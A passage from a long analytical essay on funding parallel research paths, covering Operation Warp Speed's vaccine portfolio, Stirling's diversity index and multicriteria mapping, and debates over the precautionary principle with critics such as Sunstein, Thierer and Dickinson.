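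Zeppini and van den Bergh (2013), in *Optimal Diversity in Investments with Recombinant Innovation*, worked out the conditions mathematically. A funder divides a budget between two technologies, giving a share α to one and 1 − α to the other. A separate sum pays for developing a combination of the two, which is most likely to emerge when the split is even. If spending everything on one technology yields a benefit of 1, dividing the budget yields

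α^*s* + (1 − α)^*s* + *C*^*s* α^*s* (1 − α)^*s*.

The exponent *s* measures returns to scale. When *s* = 1, doubling the investment doubles the benefit, and when *s* is higher, the benefit more than doubles. *C* measures the strength of recombination and depends on how effective the research is and how much money goes into the combination.

When *s* = 1.2, a moderate advantage for large scale, an even split without recombination yields 0.87, which is 13 percent less than specialising. With *C* = 1, the new combination adds 0.19, bringing the total to 1.06 and making the split better than specialising. At *s* = 1.5 the total is only 0.83. The split is better only when *s* is below about 1.27. In a version of the model where a combination becomes more likely as the original technologies grow, specialising is better over short periods. Variety becomes better later, but the wait lengthens as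 returns to scale increase, and if those returns are high enough, variety never becomes better.

However, the comparison is biased towards variety, because *C* = 1 requires extra money equal to at least a quarter of the original budget, and this money produces nothing if the funder specialises. If a specialising funder could spend it on the single technology, the benefit at *s* = 1.2 would be about 1.31, well above 1.06. With equal budgets, recombination would justify the split only if the combination were worth more than the money put into it. The hybrid car may meet that condition, but the model cannot show how often other combinations do.

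### Why markets may back too few paths

Even if several paths are worth funding, governments may not need to pay for them, since competing firms often try different things on their own. But the best number of paths for a firm can be smaller than the best number for society. A company that expected to keep half of the battery's value, with customers and imitators getting the rest, would fund two paths instead of four. Scherer notes that the benefits to society commonly exceed what innovators can capture, but that racing to be first may push firms closer to the best number for society.

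In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), the economist Daron Acemoglu identified a further problem, which affects firms' choice of technology as well as the amount of research they do. In his model, people want one technology today and will want an alternative only later. A firm that improves today's technology can sell the improvement at once. A firm that improves the alternative has to wait for demand, and by then a rival may have built a better version on top of its work. Suppose improving the alternative costs 10 and the improvement will be worth 30 when demand arrives, but there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will have overtaken the firm by then. The firm expects to earn 6 before costs, which is less than the 10 it would spend, so it does not invest. Society might still have gained from the investment, because the rival would have built on the firm's work.

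Acemoglu concluded that markets can produce too little diversity and that a planner who considered all the benefits would choose a wider range of research and achieve faster growth. He also found that diversity among researchers partly remedies this, because some people keep working on an alternative that interests them or suits their skills even when profit alone would not justify it.

This supports the pluralist case even without powerful incumbents or bad faith. But real governments, unlike Acemoglu's planner, don't know which alternatives people will eventually want, and they also face lobbying. The model is a stronger reason to support neglected research, for example through grants open to many approaches, than to have officials pick particular technologies.

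### Operation Warp Speed

The American COVID-19 vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, is a recent large-scale example of pursuing one goal by parallel paths. The government launched it in May 2020, aiming to deliver 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, two of its leaders, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year that they planned to back two vaccine candidates in each of four technologies, so that a problem with one technology would not cause the whole programme to fail.

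They announced six candidates, covering three of the four technologies. Messenger RNA vaccines carry genetic instructions that cells use to make a viral protein. Adenovirus vaccines deliver such instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the protein itself. The table lists the main sums the US health department had announced by the end of August 2020, which add up to about $11 billion. Later purchases raised the total.

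| Developer | Technology | Federal commitment | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | Messenger RNA | $1.95 billion | Authorised December 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | About $2.5 billion | Authorised December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Adenovirus | About $1.5 billion | Authorised February 2021, restricted in 2022 because of rare blood clots |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford University | Adenovirus | Up to $1.2 billion | Never authorised, though widely used elsewhere |
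| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Authorised July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion | Never authorised |

The case for parallel work was strong because each month of the pandemic killed thousands of people and cost many billions of dollars. Trying the candidates one after another would have saved money but lost more through delay. The government also paid companies to manufacture doses before they had trial results, accepting that it might have to throw some away. Scherer lists both overlapping stages like this and parallel paths as ways to save time by spending more money.

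Variety between technologies also seems to have mattered more than the number of candidates, because candidates that shared a technology had similar outcomes. Both messenger RNA candidates succeeded within the year, both protein candidates were late, and doctors linked both adenovirus vaccines to the same rare clotting disorder. Before the pandemic, no regulator had licensed a messenger RNA vaccine, whereas doctors had used protein vaccines for decades. A government that trusted this longer record and backed only the two protein candidates would have had no authorised vaccine until the summer of 2022.

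Candidates based on different technologies also shared some weaknesses. All six targeted the virus's spike protein, so if that had been the wrong target, all six might have failed. Janssen and AstraZeneca had separate research programmes, but both depended on a factory in Baltimore, where a mix-up of ingredients in early 2021 ruined as many as 15 million Janssen doses.

It is harder to say how much of the success was due to the programme. Pfizer accepted no American government money for development, only an order for doses that depended on authorisation, and it might have succeeded without the order. One successful case is also weak evidence of the usual return on parallel funding. But the programme could succeed even if some candidates failed. With so much at stake, it was reasonable to insure against failure by spending several billion dollars on vaccines that ended up arriving late or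 not at all.

Operation Warp Speed offers much less guidance when people disagree about the goal. Its organisers wanted to protect Americans quickly, and the regulator asked for a vaccine that was at least 50 percent effective, so trials could show which candidates worked. A health minister in a poor country might have ranked the same vaccines differently, because Pfizer's originally needed storage at about −70°C, while AstraZeneca's kept in an ordinary refrigerator and cost only a few dollars a dose. Other people wanted more of the money to go to treatments, better ventilation or factories in countries that had none, and vaccine trials could not test whether they were right.

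The value of extra paths also depends on whether they serve the same goal. In the battery example, extra paths lose value because one success is enough. If each path met a separate need worth 100, every path would be worth 20 however the others fared, and the government should fund them all if it had the money. Scherer likewise found that the case for parallel work is stronger when a second success has value of its own. But someone first has to decide that each need is worth 100, and a group whose needs the government values at zero will get no path.

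## How can one tell whether the paths differ?

Funders need a way to tell whether their projects differ, since projects that share a weakness can all fail together. Stirling proposed an index of how diverse a set of options is, and helped develop multicriteria mapping, an interview method that records how different people judge the options. Using the index requires something like these interviews, because people disagree about which differences matter.

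### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007) observed in *A General Framework for Analyzing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* that "diversity" means some combination of three properties in fields as different as ecology and finance. Variety is the number of categories. Balance is how evenly things are spread across them. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Diversity increases when any one of these increases and the other two stay the same.

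Each property can mislead on its own. Twenty beetle species are less diverse than a smaller group of species that includes insects, reptiles and mammals. An electricity system that draws equally on coal, nuclear power and renewables has fewer sources than one that draws equally on oil, gas and two kinds of coal, yet it is more diverse. But three very different sources may provide little diversity if one of them supplies 90 percent of the power.

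Variety and balance also depend on how someone divides the options into categories. "Renewable energy" can be one category or half a dozen, including wind, solar, hydroelectric and tidal power. An official could therefore make a research programme look more varied just by relabelling it.

### Stirling's index

To combine the three properties, Stirling takes each pair of options and multiplies the distance between them by their shares of the total. He then adds up the results:

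Δ = Σ (*d*ᵢⱼ)^*a* × (*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ)^*b*

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of options *i* and *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, for example on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The sum counts every pair once.

The exponent *a* sets how much distance matters. When *a* is 0, every distance counts as 1, so near-copies count as much as real alternatives. When *a* is 1, a pair at distance 0.9 counts nine times as much as a pair at distance 0.1, and when *a* is 2 it counts 81 times as much. The exponent *b* sets how much balance matters. When *b* is 0, a project with 1 percent of the budget counts as much as one with half. When *b* is 1, two projects that split a budget 99 to 1 score about a twenty-fifth of what they would with an even split.

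The table compares four equal projects that are all 0.1 apart with two equal projects that are 0.9 apart.

| *a* | *b* | What the sum reflects | Four similar projects | Two different projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Variety (the number of pairs) | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Variety and balance | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | Variety and disparity | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | All three | 0.0375 | 0.225 |

With both exponents at 1, each of the six pairs of similar projects adds 0.1 × ¼ × ¼ = 0.00625, for a total of 0.0375. The single pair of different projects adds 0.9 × ½ × ½ = 0.225, six times that total. Someone who only counted projects would rank the two portfolios in the opposite order.

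Several older indices are special cases of this sum. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it is half the Gini–Simpson index, which ecologists use for the chance that two randomly chosen animals belong to different species. The Gini–Simpson index is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, and that sum of squares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which American regulators use to measure market concentration. With both exponents at 1, Stirling's sum is half an index that C. R. Rao derived in 1982. A colleague told Stirling about Rao's work only after a journal had accepted Stirling's paper, and researchers now call the measure Rao–Stirling diversity.

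*An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) describes Rao's version as the expected difference between two random draws. If someone picked two pounds of the research budget at random, the projects those pounds paid for would differ by 0.075 on average in the portfolio of four and by 0.45 in the portfolio of two. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) describes related measures that convert such figures into an equivalent number of completely dissimilar species. One of these measures divides 1 by the average similarity of two draws. By that measure, the four similar projects are equivalent to 1.08 completely different ones, and the two different projects to 1.82.

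### Problems with the formula

Stirling wanted his index to be highest when all the options have equal shares. Rousseau, in *The repeat rate* (2018), accepted it as a measure of diversity but showed that it does not meet this requirement. Suppose projects A and B are 0.1 apart and project C is 0.9 from both. Equal shares score 0.211, but giving half the money to C and a quarter each to A and B scores 0.231. This result is sensible, since A and B are almost the same project and equal shares would spend two-thirds of the budget on it. The problem is that Stirling's requirements conflict. He also wanted the score to stay the same when someone merely divides a category in two, and an index with that property cannot always be highest for equal shares.

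Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*, proposed measuring the three properties separately and multiplying them. They were dissatisfied with Stirling's index because, when applied to the patents of twenty cities, it had ranked Rotterdam and Jerusalem above Shanghai and Paris. Their index ranked Shanghai first and Rotterdam sixteenth. That may be closer to what most people expect, but this is weak evidence without an independent measure of the right order. Their index is also easier to change by relabelling. If an official divides one of the two different projects into two identical halves on paper, Stirling's score stays at 0.225, while theirs falls by at least a sixth.

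The formula compares options only in pairs, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a hedge. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, showed what this can miss, using industries that employ some of the same occupations. The same structure can arise with suppliers. Suppose three projects have three suppliers each. If all three projects share one supplier, its failure could stop them all. If each pair of projects shares a different supplier, no single supplier's failure can stop more than two. In both cases, any two projects share one of the five suppliers they use between them, so Stirling's index is 4/15.

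Van Dam's alternative measure does distinguish the two cases, but it scores the projects with a common supplier higher (2.08 against 1.89) because they use seven suppliers in total and the others use six. A funder worried about a single point of failure would want the opposite order. Whatever general index funders use, they still need to ask what could make all the projects fail at once.

Direct tests of such measures are rare. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them on collections of text, which are easier to vary than technologies. They built sets of five collections that differed only in variety, only in balance or only in disparity, and checked whether each measure put them in the right order. One measure was the average distance between pairs of texts, which ranks collections of equal size in the same order as Stirling's index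 if each text counts as its own category. It did well on simulated data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its average correlation with the right order fell by about half, and several other measures did better. Its performance also varied with the language model used to calculate distances. Disparity was the hardest property to detect. These results may not carry over to technologies, but the distance between two reactors or two crops is probably no easier to measure than the distance between two sentences.

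### Who decides what counts as different

Somebody has to supply the distances for the formula, and two people can choose different ones without either being mistaken. Suppose one cares mainly about fuel and puts coal and nuclear power 0.8 apart, but nuclear power and rooftop solar panels only 0.2 apart, since neither emits carbon. The other cares mainly about who controls the supply and swaps the figures, because coal and nuclear plants are both large and centralised. For the first person, an even mix of coal and nuclear power scores 0.2 and an even mix of nuclear and solar power scores 0.05. For the second, the scores are reversed.

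Stirling accepts this. He calls the formula a "heuristic" for exploring how conclusions change with assumptions, and denies that any single index could settle how diverse something is. In his illustrative data on 29 ways of generating British electricity, whether a plant is centralised counts twice as much as whether it burns fossil fuel. He presents this weighting as one hypothetical point of view among many.

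The choice of distances can also hide a shared weakness. The vaccine candidates in Operation Warp Speed would have scored well on a diversity index based on technology, but zero on one based on their shared target, the spike protein. An advocate can choose the attributes that make a favoured technology look distinctive. Stirling points out that diversity is a property of a whole set of options, so it makes no sense to call a single technology "diverse".

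### Trading diversity against performance

The index has no term for quality, so two hopeless projects that are 0.9 apart score 0.225, the same as two excellent ones equally far apart. Stirling therefore calculates a portfolio's value as the average performance of its options, weighted by their shares, plus δ times its diversity score, where δ is how much the evaluator cares about diversity. He also allows for multipliers on pairs of options that work unusually well or badly together.

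Suppose the leading technology performs at 10 and a completely different alternative performs at 6. If the leader gets a share *p* of the budget, the portfolio is worth

10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) + δ*p*(1 − *p*).

When δ is 4 or less, the best choice is to spend everything on the leader. The leader's best share falls to 70 percent when δ is 10 and to 60 percent when δ is 20. A poor alternative that performs at 1 would get 5 percent when δ is 10. An alternative that performs at 6 but is nearly a copy of the leader, at distance 0.1, would get nothing unless δ were above 40. The formula therefore does not justify funding a technology merely because it is unfashionable.

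But there is no obvious way to find the right value of δ. Stirling varies it from zero upwards and shows the best mix at each value. He suggests a low δ for someone confident in the performance estimates, and a high one for someone worried about surprises, lock-in or the interests of people who favour other options. These are separate worries, and a reader can't tell from δ alone which of them led someone to choose a high value. If a funder can estimate how likely the projects are to succeed, and to fail together, it is better to calculate the value of an extra path directly. Stirling's formula is for cases where nobody can make such estimates with confidence, and in those cases the performance scores are doubtful too.

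### Multicriteria mapping

Multicriteria mapping collects judgements of performance from one person or small group at a time. It began in 1997, according to the STEPS Centre's *Multicriteria Mapping*, in a joint project on GM foods by industry, government, academics and campaign groups. Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, describe an interview that usually takes two hours or more and has five steps:

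1. **Options.** The researchers define some core options that every participant appraises, so that they can compare the results. Participants can add options of their own.
2. **Criteria.** Each participant decides what to judge the options by, such as cost or safety. A participant can also reject an option on principle, whatever its other merits.
3. **Scores.** The participant gives each option a low score under pessimistic assumptions and a high score under optimistic ones, for every criterion, and explains what each score depends on. This is the longest step, at 60 to 90 minutes.
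4. **Weights.** The participant says how much each criterion matters.
5. **Review.** The software combines the scores and weights into a range for each option. The participant checks whether the result reflects their view, and can go back and change earlier answers.

A hypothetical town is choosing between a heat pump in every home and a network of hot-water pipes from a central plant. On cost, heat pumps score 40 to 70 out of 100 and the network scores 60 to 80. On avoiding disruption, heat pumps score 50 to 60 and the network scores 20 to 40. For simplicity, an engineer and a tenant in this example agree on these scores, though real participants often would not. The engineer gives cost 70 percent of the weight, and the tenant gives it 30 percent.

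| | Heat pumps | Pipe network |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 43–67 | 48–68 |
| Tenant | 47–63 | 32–52 |
| Average of the two | 45–65 | 40–60 |

Heat pumps score higher on average, but the average doesn't show that the engineer slightly prefers the network, or that the two people disagree about priorities rather than facts. The separate results are more useful. For example, if the engineer's high score for heat pumps depends on cheap electricity, the town council learns that a lower electricity price could lead the engineer to prefer heat pumps.

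Coburn and colleagues tell researchers to treat the reasons as at least as important as the numbers. Their software can average the results of a group, but they warn that using the method just to produce a single final view defeats its purpose. Even averages within groups can mislead. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) used a different method to rank 691 designs for an energy system, and people with similar rankings did not fall into the stakeholder groups the researchers had defined beforehand.

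The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* describes a project on obesity, run from 2003 to 2006, in which more than 180 people in nine countries used the method to appraise 12 strategies, from food labelling to transport planning. In a variant called deliberative mapping, members of the public and specialists go through parallel exercises and then come together. The STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* lists applications to Britain's shortage of donor kidneys and the disposal of its radioactive waste.

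Researchers using this method can still leave out a view or make one option look marginal, because they choose the participants and the core options. The participants are not a random sample, so the number who favour an option is weak evidence of public opinion. They also score many things outside their expertise, and they cannot score dangers that nobody has thought of. Their ranges record how uncertain they feel, and nobody has checked those ranges against what later happened.

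### Arrow's result and the case against averaging

Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, supports this refusal to average with Arrow's proof about combining preferences. Suppose one person ranks nuclear power first, wind second and carbon capture third. Another ranks wind first, then carbon capture, then nuclear power. A third ranks carbon capture first, then nuclear power, then wind. Two of the three prefer nuclear power to wind, two prefer wind to carbon capture, and two prefer carbon capture to nuclear power, so majority voting on pairs produces no winner. Arrow's proof implies that every other rule also has some failing.

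Stirling infers that no general form of analysis can guarantee a uniquely best answer. This goes a little beyond Arrow's proof, which concerns rankings. Multicriteria mapping produces numbers, and if one person's 60 meant the same as another's, an analyst could add them up without running into Arrow's problem. The stronger objection to averaging is that the numbers have no common meaning, because each participant picks the criteria and sets the scale. Anyone who averages them is therefore making a political decision about how much each person's view should count, even if software does the calculation.

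Arrow's proof also doesn't show that people will disagree in any particular case. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, no design ranked first for every stakeholder, and the cheapest ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder. Yet several designs did comparably well for all of them. Keeping the rankings separate can help people find a compromise like this, which a cost calculation or a list of everyone's first choices would not reveal.

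### Opening up, closing down and the missing verdict

In Stirling's terms, multicriteria mapping opens up a decision, and an appraisal that ends in one recommendation closes it down. In *“Opening Up” and “Closing Down”*, he argues that expert analysis and public participation can each do either, and that both are equally easy to use to justify a choice already made. For example, a citizens' jury closes down a decision if it has to reach a single verdict, while a technical risk assessment can open one up by reporting how its results change under other assumptions.

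He also separates appraisal from commitment. Officials can open up the appraisal and then commit to a single option, as they must when a town has room for only one heating network.

One objection is that a map that recommends no option leaves officials free to do as they like. A minister who receives twenty rankings can quote whichever one supports the existing plan. A single recommendation creates some pressure, because a minister who rejects it has to explain why. Opening up may also change little. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) note that efforts to increase participation in science and innovation have often struggled to make technology more responsive to society. The University of Sussex reports that the obesity project's results were discussed at European policy events, but this does not show that any government changed its policy because of them.

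Stirling replies that officials will still make decisions, but will have to present them openly as political choices rather than as scientific conclusions. He has a point, because a single recommendation also leaves officials plenty of freedom to choose the experts, options and assumptions beforehand, when few people are watching. A published map lets critics see which participants' assumptions support the minister's choice. It can also narrow the choice, since an option that ranks low for every participant even on optimistic assumptions is hard to defend.

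But this works only if somebody can make the minister explain the decision. Coburn and colleagues ask researchers to publish their results, and a legislature could go further by requiring officials to state which assumptions they accepted and what evidence would change their minds. Without such a requirement, a minister can ignore a map at least as easily as a recommendation.

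## Does precaution have to come at the expense of innovation?

Governments often have to decide about a technology while scientists still disagree about its dangers. The best-known guide for such decisions is the precautionary principle, which critics say slows innovation. Stirling holds that it changes the direction of innovation without stopping it. Whether he is right depends on how strictly a government interprets the principle and what alternatives people have to the technology it restricts.

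### What the principle asks of governments

The precautionary principle grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, where it was called the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle". Its German supporters saw innovation and jobs as part of its purpose, according to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001). Most governments have accepted the wording in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

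Suppose a factory wants to discharge a new solvent into a river, and early tests suggest that it could wipe out the fish. Under Principle 15, officials can't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action. But they don't have to ban the solvent, since a filter might be enough, and they can still reject a measure that costs too much for what it would achieve.

*Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) finds four features in Principle 15 that most versions of the precautionary principle share. The principle applies only where scientific uncertainty coincides with a threat of serious or irreversible harm. It openly favours values such as health and the environment over commercial interests. It calls for more careful reasoning about what to do, which may or may not lead to a ban. It applies equally to every option, including doing nothing.

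Principle 15 states the trigger and the concern for the environment, but it mentions neither alternatives nor the harm that a precautionary measure might itself cause. The equal treatment of every option is Stirling's interpretation. His defence of precaution relies heavily on it, because a government that examined only new technologies would protect old ones, however dangerous they were.

Other versions are stricter. Some put the burden of proof on developers, who must show that a product is safe before anyone may use it. *The Idea of Precaution* examines a duty to prevent possible damage, or keep it within permissible limits, even when its probability is known only to be above zero. If no serious harm were permissible, this duty would stop almost every first trial of a drug in people, since laboratory tests can't rule out a serious reaction.

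Critics also complain that the principle is vague, because nobody can say exactly what counts as "serious". Stirling answers that other legal principles, such as proportionality, are also vague. Courts and regulators make them usable by developing detailed methods, and he thinks they should do the same for precaution.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

In an ordinary risk assessment, experts multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability, so they have to know both. Stirling distinguishes four states of knowledge, based on whether people can say what might happen and whether they can say how likely it is.

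| State | What might happen | How likely it is | Example | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Known | Airline accidents | Risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis |
| Uncertainty | Known | Unknown | Antibiotics in animal feed in the 1960s | Scenarios, ranges, tests of how results change with assumptions |
| Ambiguity | In dispute | May be known | GM crops | Multicriteria mapping, workshops with the public |
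| Ignorance | Partly unknown | Unknown | CFCs before 1974 | Monitoring, open-ended research, reversible and varied technologies |

Airlines have decades of accident records, so experts can calculate the danger of a flight with some confidence. In 1969, the British government's Swann Committee considered the routine use of antibiotics in animal feed. It knew that bacteria might become resistant and spread to people, but it had no reliable estimate of how likely this was. It recommended action because it judged the evidence good enough despite the gaps.

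Ambiguity can remain even when the outcomes are known. Two people may agree that a GM crop has raised yields and given a seed company more control over farmers, but disagree about whether that control is a harm. Better forecasts would not resolve their disagreement. Ignorance means that nobody has thought of the outcome that matters. CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were safer in ordinary use than the chemicals they replaced. No risk assessment could have included the danger to the ozone layer until 1974, when scientists proposed how CFCs could destroy it.

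The four states usually occur together, and people may disagree about which best describes a problem. Experts can also mistake uncertainty for risk. In a 2010 article in *Nature*, Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported little or no uncertainty, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and together could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

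When nobody knows the probabilities, officials can still compare options by other rules. Suppose a government is considering a new pesticide that may kill pollinating insects. It could approve the pesticide everywhere, try it in one region, or refuse it.

| | If the pesticide is harmless | If it kills pollinators |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everywhere | 100 | −200 |
| Try in one region | 40 | −30 |
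| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

An official could approve the technology because approval has the best possible result, or refuse it to avoid the worst one. A third rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between the result and the best one available in hindsight. This rule favours the regional trial, whose largest regret is 60, compared with 100 for refusal and 200 for approval. All three rules are reasonable, so the choice between them depends on how the official weighs losses against missed gains.

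Some statisticians see no need for such rules. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* notes that Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, consider probability the only coherent basis for comparing options with uncertain outcomes. In the pesticide example, approval has the best average outcome if the probability of harm is below 26 percent, and refusal does if it is above 57 percent. An official who chooses the trial is acting as if the probability were between those figures, and a Bayesian would ask the official to state that assumption.

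Stirling accepts that people can put numbers on their beliefs but denies that there is one objectively correct number for a committee to use. If one expert puts the probability of harm at 10 percent and another at 40 percent, a committee that averages them to 25 percent will recommend approval, even though a trial would be the better choice if the second expert is right. A Bayesian could avoid this by reporting both figures, which would give Stirling most of what he wants.

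He also objects to the European Commission's practice of leaving precaution to the officials who manage risks after scientists have assessed them. By then, the scientists will have decided which harms and alternatives to consider. If they looked only at one chemical's known effects, the officials would have little basis for comparing it with anything else.

### Learning from late warnings

Researchers showed in 1897 that benzene, an industrial solvent, was a powerful poison to bone marrow, and identified a danger to the lungs from asbestos a year later. Governments made little progress in limiting the damage from either until the 1960s and 1970s. *Twelve late lessons* is the concluding chapter of a European Environment Agency report that examined these and other cases to find out why action came so late. Stirling, one of the report's editors, later drew on it for a 17-point checklist for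 appraising technologies. Its main recommendations are:

- Look beyond the harms that people already know about. A substance that persists, spreads easily or builds up in living things will make any surprise worse. CFCs, the industrial chemicals known as PCBs and the petrol additive MTBE were all persistent and mobile, and enough was known at the outset to raise concern.
- Study what happens in practice. After the cattle disease BSE appeared in Britain, many slaughterhouses broke the rules for keeping dangerous tissue out of meat.
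- Question the claimed benefits and compare alternatives. Regulators licensed DES, a synthetic hormone, for pregnant women without enough scrutiny of whether it helped them, and it later harmed their children.
- Listen to people outside the expert committee, and test what they say. Workers recognised the dangers of asbestos and PCBs before regulators did. But some asbestos workers also pointed to healthy pensioners at the company Christmas party as evidence that asbestos was safe.
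- Keep regulators independent. The British ministry that handled BSE answered to the farming industry first and consumers second.
- Investigate open questions promptly and keep monitoring. Vets identified BSE in 1986, but the ministry did not start testing whether cows passed it to their calves until 1989. The research eventually showed that they did.
- Start early, and favour technologies that people can adapt or reverse.

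Officials who use the checklist also decide openly how much proof they need. Scientists normally take great care to avoid false alarms, but this makes them miss more real dangers, especially in smaller studies. A small study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose a disease strikes one worker in 1,000 each year, and a solvent doubles the rate. A one-year study of 1,000 exposed workers will find two cases on average. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5 percent, the researchers must see at least four cases before they report an effect, so they will miss this one 86 percent of the time. With 10,000 workers, they would miss it 16 percent of the time.

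The cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* probably make precaution look better than it is, because the editors chose hazards that turned out to be real. The second volume (2013) describes the first as asking whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm, which leaves out products that regulators delayed for no good reason. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four really were false alarms. This suggests that critics had chosen their examples badly, but it does not show how often precaution goes wrong, because nobody has a list of the harmless products that never reached the market.

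Precautionary appraisal is also slow. Stirling concedes that the money, attention and time it takes are more immediate and visible than the harm it may prevent. He therefore proposes to screen technologies first. Familiar products would get an ordinary risk assessment, disputes about values would go to public deliberation, and only cases of serious and uncertain harm would get a full precautionary appraisal. This would save effort, although a screening panel could not recognise a danger like the one from CFCs, which looked harmless when they were new.

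### The branching argument

Stirling's claim that precaution steers innovation without stopping it can be set out in five steps:

1. People can usually meet a need in more than one way.
2. These ways compete for money, skills and customers.
3. Holding one of them back therefore helps the others.
4. Precaution holds back particular technologies, and does not hold back technology in general.
5. So precaution steers innovation and does not stop it.

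He says, for example, that limits on nuclear power help renewable energy, and that limits on GM crops help marker-assisted breeding. He adds that precaution often stops nothing, because it can consist of safety standards, licences, monitoring, labels or rules on compensation.

Restraint can even correct a bias in the market. The European Environment Agency points out that the prices of asbestos, CFCs and PCBs did not include the damage they did to health and the environment. The omission gave them an unfair advantage and kept technically superior substitutes off the market for longer. In such cases, a tax or restriction gives inventors of substitutes a better chance.

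But the argument has a gap between its third and fifth steps, because a restriction can help a technology's rivals and still reduce innovation overall. Suppose companies spend £60 million a year on pesticide research and £40 million on research into controlling pests with other insects. The government bans the pesticides. The companies move £35 million of the pesticide budget to insect research and spend the other £25 million in a different industry. Insect research nearly doubles, as Stirling would predict, but total research on pest control falls from £100 million to £75 million.

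The European Environment Agency cites asbestos, CFCs, PCBs and farm antibiotics as cases where restricting one option may have stimulated innovation in others. It does not compare these gains with the costs of the restrictions. Its editors say costs and benefits were the hardest question for the case-study writers, and that a general analysis was beyond the report's scope. The cases therefore support the claim that restrictions can redirect innovation, but do not show how much innovation is lost.

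### The critics and Stirling's replies

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but it also delays drugs that would have saved lives. People may die whether a regulator approves a drug now or waits, so a rule against taking any such risk allows neither. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Luján and Todt, in *Precaution*, also accept that people can use the principle to justify very different decisions, including opposite ones about the same technology.

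Stirling replies that officials should apply precaution to all the options, so they would compare the dangers of approving the drug with those of delaying it. This avoids the paralysis, but officials then can't use the principle to decide when both choices might end in disaster. Stirling accepts this because he regards precaution as a way of investigating a decision, not a rule for making it. Sunstein supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The two therefore differ mostly over how often officials know enough to rely on cost-benefit analysis.

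Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that if governments base their laws on worst cases, the best cases will never happen. These losses are easy to ignore because people never see the products that such laws blocked. Thierer would still let governments intervene when someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Otherwise, he prefers to let people experiment and to rely on courts, insurers and consumer-protection agencies when something goes wrong.

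Stirling calls such ideas "relatively casual" compared with decades of law and negotiation on precaution, but this does not answer Thierer's argument. Stirling's point that precaution can mean monitoring or labelling is a better reply, since both leave people free to experiment. The history of asbestos also shows the danger of waiting. Some American and Canadian insurers were already wary of covering asbestos by 1918, as Thierer might have hoped, but the insurance industry did not stay cautious and later lost billions of dollars. Thierer's approach works best for harms that appear quickly and can be fixed, such as a fault in a phone app, and works badly for a disease that takes thirty years to develop.

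The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to precaution. He wants governments to count the benefits they would lose by restricting a technology, and he puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction. Stirling can agree about the benefits, since his checklist requires officials to consider them. The remaining disagreement is about inconclusive evidence, where More would let the developer go ahead and Principle 15 supports protective measures. Which is better depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would do more damage, which varies by technology.

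In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Dickinson argues that governments rarely need new laws for new technologies. He describes a cycle that began with the printing press, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. He doubts that legislators can know enough to do this well. After at least a century of interest in the question, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, so he sees little hope of writing wise rules for generative AI. Rules are also hard to update once they exist. He would rather let judges apply the general law on injury, contracts and fraud.

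Dickinson accepts that regulation can redirect innovation, but he doesn't count this in regulation's favour. He writes that innovators may move to less regulated fields "not because those areas are more fruitful" but because the law is more tolerant there. This seriously challenges the branching argument, because he accepts most of its premises but denies that the new direction is likely to be better. Stirling would answer that comparing options carefully makes a good direction more likely. That is plausible when officials know of a safer substitute, but much less plausible when they restrict a technology without looking at what people will do instead.

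Both writers fear that established companies will control the regulators, but they draw opposite conclusions. Stirling sees precaution as a defence against companies that play down the dangers of their products, as asbestos companies did. Dickinson expects large companies to shape new rules to suit themselves. He cites a Mississippi law that requires social media services to check users' ages. The small network Bluesky withdrew from the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Cases like this should worry pluralists, because an expensive precaution can leave only the largest companies in the market. But under the general law that Dickinson prefers, people who sue for an injury usually have to show who caused it, which is difficult when a disease appears decades later and has several possible causes.

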